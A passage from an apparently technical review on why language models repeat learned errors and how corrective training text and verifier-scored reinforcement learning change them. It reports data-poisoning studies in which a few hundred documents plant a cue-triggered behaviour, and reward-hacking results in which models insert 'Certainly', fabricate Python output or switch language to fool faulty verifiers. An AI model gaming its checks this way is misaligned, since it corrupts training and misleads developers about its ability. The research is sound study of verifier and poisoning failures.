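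The law implies that each added correction lowers the error rate less than the one before. Starting from 100 common statements to one rare one, a single extra rare statement halves the ratio and lowers the error rate by α log 2. The next reduction of the same size takes two more statements, and the one after that takes four. But Zhang and colleagues studied rare truths that common truths obscure, not corrections that contradict a common error. When a correction appears in the same context as the error, no words in that context distinguish the two, so the correction should do worse than a rare truth.

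The effect of contradictory corrections also depends on context. In a single context, evenly divided corrections never raise the model's probability of giving the true answer above half. But if the people who repeat the false claim and the people who correct it write in recognisably different styles, the model can learn both answers and give whichever one fits the style of the question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes this as a conflict within the model's memory, in which similar questions get different answers because the training text disagreed. It also cites an earlier finding that models are less certain about disputed facts than about settled ones.

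Corrections can fail even when they outnumber the error, if they give different answers. Suppose that 900 statements give the same false date for an event and 1,500 give other dates, divided evenly among three. Each of those three dates has only 500 statements, so the false date remains the most probable answer. A true date can likewise remain the most probable answer when most statements are wrong but give different dates.

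### Undoing an error after training

A developer who discovers a false claim in the training text might remove it and carry on training. Tian and Rizoiu tried this with models that had learned false capitals, training them for another 2,048 steps on geography statements that left out the affected countries. The models gave the false city in response to 121 of 165 prompts before the extra training and 146 afterwards, and the number rose in each of the three runs. A tally of true and false claims would lead us to expect the error to persist, because the new text didn't mention those capitals, but not to become more frequent. However, more practice with geography may simply have made the models more likely to answer with the name of a city.

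Training on the matching true statements worked much better. After 512 steps, the models gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in all 165 comparisons. After 512 steps without the affected countries, they did so in nine. The true statements covered every affected country, and the same round of training included no false statements that contradicted them.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models could use the facts they had regained. They built a guessing game with eight candidate cities for a country's capital: the true capital, the false one from training and six others. The model never sees the full list. It answers seven questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The correct answers for any two cities differ on exactly four of the seven questions, so the rule still finds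 the true capital if the model makes one mistake. A random pick would be right 12.5% of the time. Because the rule is fixed, a change in the city it picks must come from a change in the model's answers.

Even before any correction, the models' direct answers poorly predicted their answers in the game. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country. On average, each model then preferred the false capital on 96% to 100% of direct questions, but its answers in the game led to the false card only 3% to 21% of the time.

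In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text. Before correction, the models still found the right card in 81% to 94% of games, depending on the run. After correction, they preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but found the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Control models that had learned only true capitals scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

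The corrected models' answers in the game had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and to 49.0% of those for which it was wrong. The false capitals did not directly cause the failures, since the models' answers led to the false card on only 25 of 825 boards. The models also did badly on questions that placed both capitals on the same side, which a model can answer correctly whichever of the two it favours. The corrective training had restored the fact but damaged the models' ability to reason with it. Tian and Rizoiu do not determine why.

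In a second experiment, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in most real text. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons and found the right card in 82.7% of games, compared with 88.8% before. The models could still use the fact in most cases, but traces of the error remained. The true capital's lead over the false one was less than half as large as in corrected control models. When Tian and Rizoiu told the models to play as if the false capital were the right one, those that had once learned it picked its card in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the controls.

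These correction figures all come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each experiment had three runs, each with a different random seed and set of capitals. Tian and Rizoiu had planned the first experiment for nine combinations of model and type of fact, but in six the models could not play the game well enough at the start. In two of the remaining three, some control models also lost the ability to play, so the loss there cannot be attributed to the falsehoods. The two experiments also differed in ways other than whether the true statements stayed in the text. The collapse to 10.8% shows that a model can give the corrected answer despite a serious loss of ability, but three runs are too few to show how often this happens.

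Correcting one detail of a false claim, such as a number, may also leave the rest of it in place. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages that varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages referred to arrests for arson, 58% of the models' answers repeated the claim of arson arrests, even though the passages gave the correct number, 24. When the passages referred to charges, none of the answers repeated the claim, even when the number was 183. Each percentage is based on only 12 answers, but the wording had an effect in the same direction in all three runs.

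Large amounts of corrective text also have drawbacks. *PretrainRL* (2026), which also attributes false answers to imbalances in the training text, warns that changing the mix of that text can introduce new biases and that forcing in facts after pretraining can make a model lose others. Tian and Rizoiu measured something like this second effect in a larger model. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.4 points after training on false capitals and by 4.1 points after equivalent training on true ones.

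A correction in the prompt avoids retraining, but it too has to compete with what the model has learned. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that contradicted a well-known fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models gave the learned answer more often for countries that people write about more. The two largest Qwen3 models did not show this pattern, perhaps because they were trained on enough text to learn even obscure capitals well. The phrasing of the question alone could shift a model's reliance on its learned answer by as much as 95 percentage points. A correction in the prompt may therefore work well for one wording and fail for another, and it does nothing for users who don't include it.

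### Why small amounts of data can still have large effects

There is good evidence that a very small amount of text can change a model, which seems to count against the third premise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred documents could teach a model an odd behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular cue. The number required was about the same for models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. If a few hundred documents can have an effect among billions of words, we might expect a few hundred corrections to overturn a myth.

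The two cases differ in what the rare text has to compete with. The cue had no other use in the ordinary text, so practically every training example that contained it showed the odd behaviour. Adding more ordinary text did not weaken that pattern, however small a share of the whole collection the rare documents made up. A correction of the myth about knuckle cracking follows the same question as the myth does, so it has to compete with every statement of the myth.

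Both results therefore follow from the same arithmetic. A pattern with no competitor only has to appear a certain number of times for the model to learn it, while a correction has to appear more often than the error. A few hundred articles might teach a model the name of a newly discovered moon, but the same number would hardly affect its answer about a moon that most of its training text calls by the wrong name.

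Souly and colleagues did not test corrections of facts, so this explanation goes beyond their experiments, but it fits their finding that the models behaved normally when the cue was absent. In one of their settings, further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the behaviour. A rare pattern can therefore fade even without direct competition, although the false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment did not fade.

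Ordinary data can also make a rare pattern stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples that all contained a cue and came from a source with an unusual trait, such as always answering in German. These examples alone had little or no effect. When they mixed in similar examples that had neither the cue nor the trait, the models began to show the trait whenever the cue appeared. Adding more of these ordinary examples strengthened the effect, within limits.

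Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples supply a contrast. In the first set, the cue always appears with the same kind of task, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the trait. The model mostly links the trait to the task, because the task makes up most of each example and learning that link takes a smaller adjustment. The trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. Examples of the same task without the trait rule out this link and leave only the cue. They strengthen the pattern because they never include the cue with a different answer. Ordinary data that does compete with the pattern can weaken it. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a trait almost stopped passing from one model to another once a quarter of the data came from a model without it.

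The format of corrections could therefore matter. Suppose every correction of a myth begins with the words "Fact check", while the myth appears everywhere else without them. The model could learn to give the true answer after that heading and the false one otherwise, and more ordinary text might strengthen this division. It would then pass any test written in the style of the corrections but keep repeating the myth to users. Clarke and colleagues did not study factual corrections, and they worked with only two small language models and one image classifier, so this prediction still needs testing. In the meantime, developers can reduce the risk by writing corrections in the variety of forms people use to ask the question.

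## How scoring a model's answers can reverse a learned error

A correction that is rare in the training text usually fails because the model also learns from every statement of the error. Someone who scores the model's own answers only needs to recognise the right one, however rarely it appeared in the text. The fourth premise is that these scores can change an answer that a few corrections in the text do not. Whether they do depends on how training uses the scores to adjust the probabilities of the model's answers.

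### From scores to probabilities

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most open reasoning models. One round of GRPO has four steps.

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Researchers call the result the answer's advantage.
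4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the model answers the knuckle question "yes" seven times and "no" three times, and the verifier accepts only "no". The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each "no" has an advantage of +1.53 and each "yes" an advantage of −0.65. If nine of the ten answers were "yes", the single "no" would have an advantage of +3, so each right answer is reinforced more strongly when right answers are rarer.

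The myth's frequency in the training text still affects how often the model answers "yes", but each "yes" gives training another chance to penalise that answer. Fine-tuning on existing text has no such penalty. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two methods by how they weight each example. Fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1, so it makes a false sentence more likely just as it does a true one. In GRPO, the weight depends on the advantage, which is negative for any answer that scores below the group's average.

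### How fast a wrong answer disappears

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the speed of this process in *Rate or Fate?*. Their simplest case has one question and two kinds of answer, right and wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers wrongly. Training changes *p* indirectly, through a number *z* that can take any value, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Each sampled wrong answer changes *z* by its advantage times (1 − *p*), and each right answer changes it by its advantage times −*p*. The model gives a wrong answer with probability *p* and a right one with probability 1 − *p*, so the average change in *z* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the average advantage of a wrong answer and that of a right one.

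That difference depends on the verifier. If it accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong answers at rate *b*, their average rewards differ by *a* − *b*, which is the discrimination index *J*. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, turns this into a difference in advantage of *J*/σ in favour of the right answer. Finally, a small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Multiplying these factors gives

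d*p*/d*t* = −η *J* *p*²(1 − *p*)² / σ,

where *t* is training time and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The spread σ equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* = *a* − *Jp* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.

Only *J* can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If *J* is positive, the wrong answer's probability falls towards zero. If *J* is zero, *p* has no average trend and drifts only because of random sampling. If *J* is negative, the wrong answer's probability rises towards one, even if the answer was rare at the start.

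The size of *J* affects how fast the model learns. If a grader judges the knuckle question correctly 60% of the time, *J* is 0.2. When the model answers "yes" 70% of the time, the formula predicts that this share will fall about a fifth as fast as it would with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues say that noise changes the "rate" of learning and not its "fate", because the model still reaches the same end point.

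The experimenters tested this on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. It trained on about 10,000 problems, with eight answers to each, while the experimenters reversed some of the verifier's decisions at random. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Problems solved after training |
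|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change around zero is abrupt. Training with a verifier that accepted wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Some of this loss may have come from the length limit, because the software gave zero reward to any answer that exceeded it, and the failing models may have written longer answers. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether models trained with a noisy verifier would eventually have caught up.

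At the same *J* of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The formula's behaviour early in training fits this result better than its behaviour late in training. A smaller σ means faster learning, and on a problem where 87% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.19 for the verifier whose only errors are rejecting right answers and 0.44 for the one whose only errors are accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues link the result to the formula's late behaviour, but late in training the formula predicts the opposite, a faster final approach when the verifier never rejects a right answer.

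Many developers also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, as *DeepSeekMath* does. The wrong answer's probability then stops falling where the penalty balances the reward. With this penalty, a lower *J* slows the fall and also leaves the wrong answer with a higher final probability. If the starting model strongly favours an error, that error may remain the most probable answer after training.

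### A verifier with a good average and one blind spot

*J* averages over all wrong answers, so it can be high even when the verifier always accepts the most common wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right date for an event 20% of the time, a popular wrong date 24% of the time, and many other wrong dates the remaining 56% of the time. The verifier accepts the right date 90% of the time, always accepts the popular wrong date, and rejects all the others. It accepts 24 of every 80 wrong answers, or 30%, so *J* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This is higher than the *J* of several verifiers that produced learning in the experiment above.

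The average reward at the start is 0.42. The right date earns 0.9 on average and the popular wrong date earns 1, so training makes both more likely at the expense of the rest. In Rad and colleagues' version of their equation for many answers, the right date's share rises from 20% to about 23% and then declines, while the popular wrong date's share approaches 100%. As the scattered dates disappear, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are ones the verifier accepts, so *J* falls from 0.6 to −0.1. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

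Rad and colleagues allow *J* to change during training, so this outcome fits their equation. But no one could have predicted it from a single measurement of *J* before training, because a signal can have a high average and still be inconsistent.

### Random and learnable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested such blind spots in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check, and planted errors in the verifier. Some errors reversed its verdict at random, while others depended on the answer, so a model could learn to trigger or avoid them. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", another accepted any answer containing "python", and a third accepted answers within 10% of the correct sum. The table shows how often the trained models gave the right sum on the first attempt.

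| Verifier during training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

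Random errors mostly slowed training, though when half of its right answers earned nothing, the OLMo model had clearly not caught up by the end. False positives that the model could learn to trigger did much more damage. When "Certainly" triggered the reward, the model put the word in front of otherwise ordinary working. Once nearly every answer contained it, all the answers in a group earned 1, so their advantages were zero and progress stopped. When "python" triggered the reward, the model began to write program code and make up the output. Such answers always earned the reward, while real arithmetic at first earned it only about a fifth of the time, so training reinforced the made-up output and the arithmetic disappeared.

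Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases to find out when accuracy plateaus and when it collapses. The outcome depended on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" were both associated with slightly worse answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, and rewarding it left the model with 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9%, and it faded during training without visible harm. The phrase "to the result" was as common as "reason step by" but was associated with better answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.

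The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models learned. Accepting near-misses on only one side of the correct sum let through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, yet the models ended up worse, probably because all the rewarded mistakes were now in the same direction. A verifier that rejected every answer in English initially rejected almost every right answer, but this only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

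A blind spot also does less harm if it is unreliable. When "python" received the undeserved reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect verifier. The errors were artificial and the task was narrow, but a model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse.

### Why some studies find noise harmless and others find it destructive

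In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and reversed all the rewards in randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score on held-out tasks stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without reversals, and with 30% reversed, within about two. The margins of error allow for larger losses, of almost three points when 20% of groups were reversed.

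The result makes sense because reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 30% of groups, 70% of the updates push the right way and 30% push the wrong way, leaving a net 40% of the original push. Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, so no wrong answer could earn a reward consistently. They note that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

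They also tried having a language model judge whether the code would pass, instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the rewards from the judge kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge, and the paper otherwise finds noise tolerable, but the second result looks like the collapse in the arithmetic experiments.

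Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that a model is especially likely to make. They used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Earlier researchers had reported that such a key did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training on the wrong key left accuracy on a standard set of competition problems 9 points lower than training on a correct one. The model trained on the wrong key did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format.

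During this training the model earned rewards 149% higher on average than with the correct key, because it already tended to give the answers in the incorrect key. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Ordinary human mistakes in training data also hurt performance. Zhu and Kang checked 600 human translations of questions into database queries and had to correct 62% of them. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals.

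Accuracy did not fall to nearly zero when the key had no right answers, as its negative *J* might suggest. On new problems, the model's first attempts were still slightly more accurate than before training. One likely reason is that each wrong entry applied to a single problem, so learning it gave the model little guidance on others, whereas the "python" rule worked on every sum.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and concluded that most of the apparent contradictions disappear when the kinds of error are considered separately. Random reversals mostly slow learning, and wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes lower its accuracy steadily as their share grows. False positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. The effect of random reversals can also vary by model. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues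 that the review covers, one model reached 72% on the competition problems when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, against 76% without noise, but a model from another family collapsed at 30%. The formula for *J* predicts only slower learning in both cases.

The distinction also limits what mathematical corrections can do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that random errors turn a true reward *R* into an average reward of *JR* + *b*, where *b* is again the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. Someone who knows both error rates can undo this by subtracting *b* and dividing by *J*. But the correction treats all accepted answers alike, so if the verifier always accepts a popular wrong answer, the correction cannot score it below the right one. Cai and colleagues also devised a method that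 needs only the rate of false negatives. Zhu and Kang tried it on the database queries and on mathematics problems with a half-wrong answer key, and found no consistent improvement, even though they supplied the true error rates for the mathematics problems.

An improvement after training is also weak evidence that the scores were right. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one model's accuracy on the same competition problems by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. The gain mostly did not appear in other model families. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the problems may have been in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete more than half of them, while a model from another family completed 4%. A test of whether feedback has corrected an error therefore needs to include a comparison with random rewards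 and use questions newer than the model.

### Right answers that the model never gives

Even a perfect verifier can only reward answers that the model produces. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Some training programs discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer.

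If the model gives the right answer with probability *c*, a group of *G* answers contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)^*G*. With eight answers, this is 94% when *c* is 30%, as it is for the knuckle question. It is 8% when *c* is 1%, and less than one in 100,000 when *c* is one in a million. Larger groups help in the middle of this range. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and a group of that size contains the right answer about 47% of the time when *c* is 1%.

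In Rad and colleagues' equation, the same difficulty slows learning. With a perfect verifier, a model that starts out wrong 99% of the time takes 11 times as long to reach 50% accuracy as one that starts out wrong 70% of the time. If the right answer starts with a probability of one in a million, the model takes more than 1,100 times as long as the one that starts at 70%. If the right answer starts with a probability of zero, *p*, the probability of a wrong answer, stays at 1 forever.

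This limit is most serious for the errors that most need correcting. If the training text contains 900 false statements and one true one, all in the same context, a model that matches those frequencies gives the truth about 0.1% of the time. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would contain the right one. Rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer would reinforce the error, because the majority answer is the false one.

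In practice, the barrier may be lower than the equation suggests. Rad and colleagues treat each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewarding careful reasoning on some medical questions might make the right answer more likely on others. But none of the experiments in this section used a popular misconception, so how much this would help is a guess.

### Whether reward training adds abilities

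Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use abilities it already has. The main evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recounts that models without reinforcement learning catch up with the trained ones when both get enough attempts. On the second view, the models could already produce the right solutions, and training only made them more frequent.

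In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with an error-free verifier, training made the Qwen model more reliable but did not help it solve more problems within sixteen attempts. When sampled in a way that favours more probable answers, the untrained model solved 53.3% of the sums at the first attempt and 93.8% within sixteen. After training, it solved 85.6% at the first attempt and 91.0% within sixteen. The OLMo model improved on both measures, from 28.3% to 93.5% at the first attempt and from 81.0% to 96.2% within sixteen.

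Training can reduce the number of problems a model solves within many attempts because it tends to narrow the model's answers to one approach. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the correct solution that was most common at the start displaces the other correct solutions, even though all of them earn the same reward. Zhu and Kang found that training with a correct answer key increased the number of problems their model could solve within many attempts, while training with the wrong key reduced it.

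*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can give a model new abilities by improving steps it can already perform, which makes possible long solutions that it could not produce before. For example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a ten-step problem about six times in a million. If practice on simpler problems raises that rate to 95%, the model solves the ten-step problem 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

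Changing the weights is often enough to correct a learned error. A model that answers "no" to the knuckle question 30% of the time can already produce the right answer, so training only has to make it the usual one. The dispute matters more for answers that the model almost never gives. Training may build up the answer to a calculation from simpler steps, but a forgotten date or an obscure capital can't be broken into steps to practise.

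### Demonstrations and hints

The obvious remedy is to show the model right answers before scoring begins. *DeepSeekMath* first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, which then solved 46.8% of the problems in a standard collection. Reinforcement learning raised this to 51.7%. A model that starts from this level gives both right and wrong answers to many of the same questions, so the scores of those answers can be compared.

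Demonstrations meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning need not outnumber the false examples. If 100 true statements among 900 false ones raise the right answer's probability to only 10%, that answer still appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight sampled answers, which is often enough for a good verifier to reward it. A set of corrections too small to fix the error on its own may therefore still work as preparation for reinforcement learning. This follows from the arithmetic of the two methods and would be simple to test on real misconceptions.

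A developer can add a hint to the question, such as the first lines of a correct solution for the model to complete. If this raises the chance of a right answer from one in a thousand to one in five, the share of groups of eight answers with at least one right answer to reward rises from under 1% to 83%. *DenoiseRL* (2026) uses a less direct form of help. It starts the model partway through a weaker model's wrong solution, so that it has to recover from the mistake, and compares this with training that starts from correct openings. Practice at recovery seems well suited to learned errors, since a model that begins with the popular wrong answer might still notice the mistake and correct it.

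The model may learn to give the right answer only when the hint is present, as can happen with corrections that always begin with "Fact check". Developers can guard against this by shortening the hints as training proceeds and by measuring success on questions without hints.

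## Feedback from tests, proofs and answer keys

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model produces, and one training run can produce hundreds of thousands of answers. Developers of mathematics and coding models therefore leave most of the scoring to programs. A program can run code on test inputs, check the steps of a formal proof, or compare a final answer with a stored one. These checks are promising sources of ground truth because their results don't depend on how often a mistake appears in human writing. But each check tests something narrower than whether an answer is right, so it can miss errors the model has learned.

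### One mistake under each kind of check

Suppose a model has to write a function that checks whether someone is old enough to vote, and the minimum age is 18. The correct condition is "at least 18", but a common mistake is to write "greater than 18", which rejects people who are exactly 18. Human code contains many such mistakes at the edge of a range, so a model can learn them like any other systematic error.

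A unit test runs the function on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A weak test suite might try the ages 10, 30 and 65, and the faulty function would pass all three. A stronger suite adds 17, 18 and 19, and the function fails at 18. The choice of inputs matters more than their number. If each test uses a random age from 0 to 99, three tests catch the mistake 3% of the time and a hundred catch it 63% of the time, while a single test at 18 always catches it.

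Suppose the model writes the faulty condition in seven attempts out of ten and the right one in three. With the stronger suite, training favours the right programs, just as it favoured "no" on the knuckle question. With the weak suite, all ten attempts pass, so every advantage is zero and the mistake stays. The mistake may even spread if a few attempts fail for another reason, such as a misspelt variable, because training then shifts probability from them to the programs that pass. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the faulty condition, being more common, will then gradually displace the right one.

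A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. A proof of the formal statement "for every age, the function returns yes exactly when the age is at least 18" covers all ages at once, so the faulty function cannot have one. But the checker certifies only the formal statement. If whoever translated the voting rule into formal language wrote "greater than 18", the checker can accept a proof for the faulty function but not for the right one, so the feedback consistently favours the mistake.

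An answer key stores final answers. Suppose the question is how many of 40 people at a meeting may vote. A model that wrongly counts only those over 18 still gets the right total unless somebody there is exactly 18. If one person in 80 is that age, the model's total is wrong on about 40% of such questions, and its mistake is rewarded on the other 60%. The right rule is rewarded every time, so over many meetings the feedback consistently favors it, though less strongly than it could. The weak test suite doesn't favor the right rule because it uses the same three ages every time. Even three random ages, drawn afresh for each attempt, would give the right condition a slightly higher average score.

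### How often the checks are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates from the studies in their review. The rates in the table have different denominators, so they show the size of each problem but cannot be used to rank the checks.

| Check | Error | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules comparing mathematics answers | Rejects right answers | 7% to 14% of right answers, on average |
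| The same kind of rules on general science | Rejects right answers | 42% to 65% of right answers |
| Tests for repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Accept a repair known to be wrong | 28.5% of sampled tasks |
| Answers translated into formal statements, then proved | Accepts wrong answers | 15.5% of accepted answers |
| Reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems | Wrong reference | 11% of solutions |
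| Human labels on steps of mathematics solutions (PRM800K) | Wrong label | About 20% of labels |

Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, because the same number can be written in many ways. A checker that compares text may reject "1/2" when the key has "0.5". Xin's audit tested four configurations of widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewritten answers and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on half of the rewritten answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

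Models learn somewhat less because of these rejections. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right, and that a model trained with these mistaken rejections corrected scored 54.5 on average, compared with 51.8 without the correction. Models also learn to write answers in the form the checker accepts, which does little harm if the answers are right.

Xin also found one checker that accepts any whole number within one of the right answer when that answer is 10,000 or more. Off-by-one mistakes get the full reward on these problems and no reward on problems with smaller answers, so a model that often miscounts by one would get useful feedback from textbook exercises but not from a population estimate.

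Program tests more often accept wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues expanded the tests for HumanEval 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Rajan searched for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects. A single attempt found one for 18.4% of the tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%. Because the search was deliberate, these figures show how many tasks have tests that accept an incorrect repair, not how often ordinary attempts produce one. Of the tests that language models had written for repairs, 61.9% were defective in the opposite way, rejecting the reference repair.

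A formal statement can be faulty even if nobody makes a mistake in the proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five collections of formal problems and reported 4,833 defects, 398 of which they confirmed by machine proof. Some statements were vacuous. For example, a claim about every number that is both above 18 and below 10 is true whatever it asserts, because no such number exists. Other statements were impossible to prove, so even a perfect model would fail them.

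A wrong reference answer can undermine a strong test suite. Programs that generate extra tests often run a reference solution to get the expected outputs. If the reference for the voting problem contains "greater than 18", the expected output for age 18 is "no". The suite then rejects every right program and accepts the faulty one, and generating more tests from the same reference would not reveal the error.

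Developers sometimes replace fixed rules with a language model that judges whether two answers match, so that fewer right answers are rejected. In one comparison on mathematics problems, however, the language model rejected 16.2% of right answers, while fixed rules rejected 10.4%. The language model also accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while the rules accepted none.

Almost all of these rates come from a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Nobody has shown the same decline for verifiers with an answer key, but a rate measured before training may no longer be accurate by the end of training.

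The pattern of errors in test results also matters. Plesner and colleagues trained models with 10% of test results reversed. When a reversal affected one test for all the attempts in a group, the best score was 0.893, close to the 0.900 without errors. When each result could be reversed separately, the best score was 0.854. Separate reversals create differences between equally good programs, and training treats those differences as real. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only two runs for each kind of error, but the result suggests that tests which fail unpredictably, such as when a machine is overloaded, deserve more attention than their failure rate implies.

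### Training on a leaky test suite

The reversals in these experiments were random, whereas a real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such errors affect training. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, EvalPlus, had generated about 105 more tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones.

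Zhang then trained two groups of copies of the model on 250 tasks, rewarding one group for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Everything else was the same, and each group had five runs of 400 steps. Afterwards Zhang scored both groups with the extra tests on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the rule for judging it before seeing the data. A loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as small.

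The group with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training. On the held-out tasks, it scored 0.20 points lower than the other group, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. The extra reward therefore came from easier tests rather than better programming, but the leaks did little measurable damage to the model's ability.

The result offers limited reassurance because neither group improved much. The gains were 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and about 1.6 points on the rest. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the total gain, and 1.5 points would be most of it. A longer run on a larger model would leave more room for the two kinds of tests to produce different results.

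The false passes were concentrated in a minority of tasks. On the 77 tasks that the check before training had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false passes. A developer can therefore find the tasks responsible for most false passes with little work, by sampling some programs before training and running them through stricter tests.

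Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found real mistakes in 47.6% of them, with an error range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow. For two other small models, the share of programs with real mistakes was 45% and 63%. Despite its errors, the stricter suite was a better reference than the original.

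### When false passes do harm

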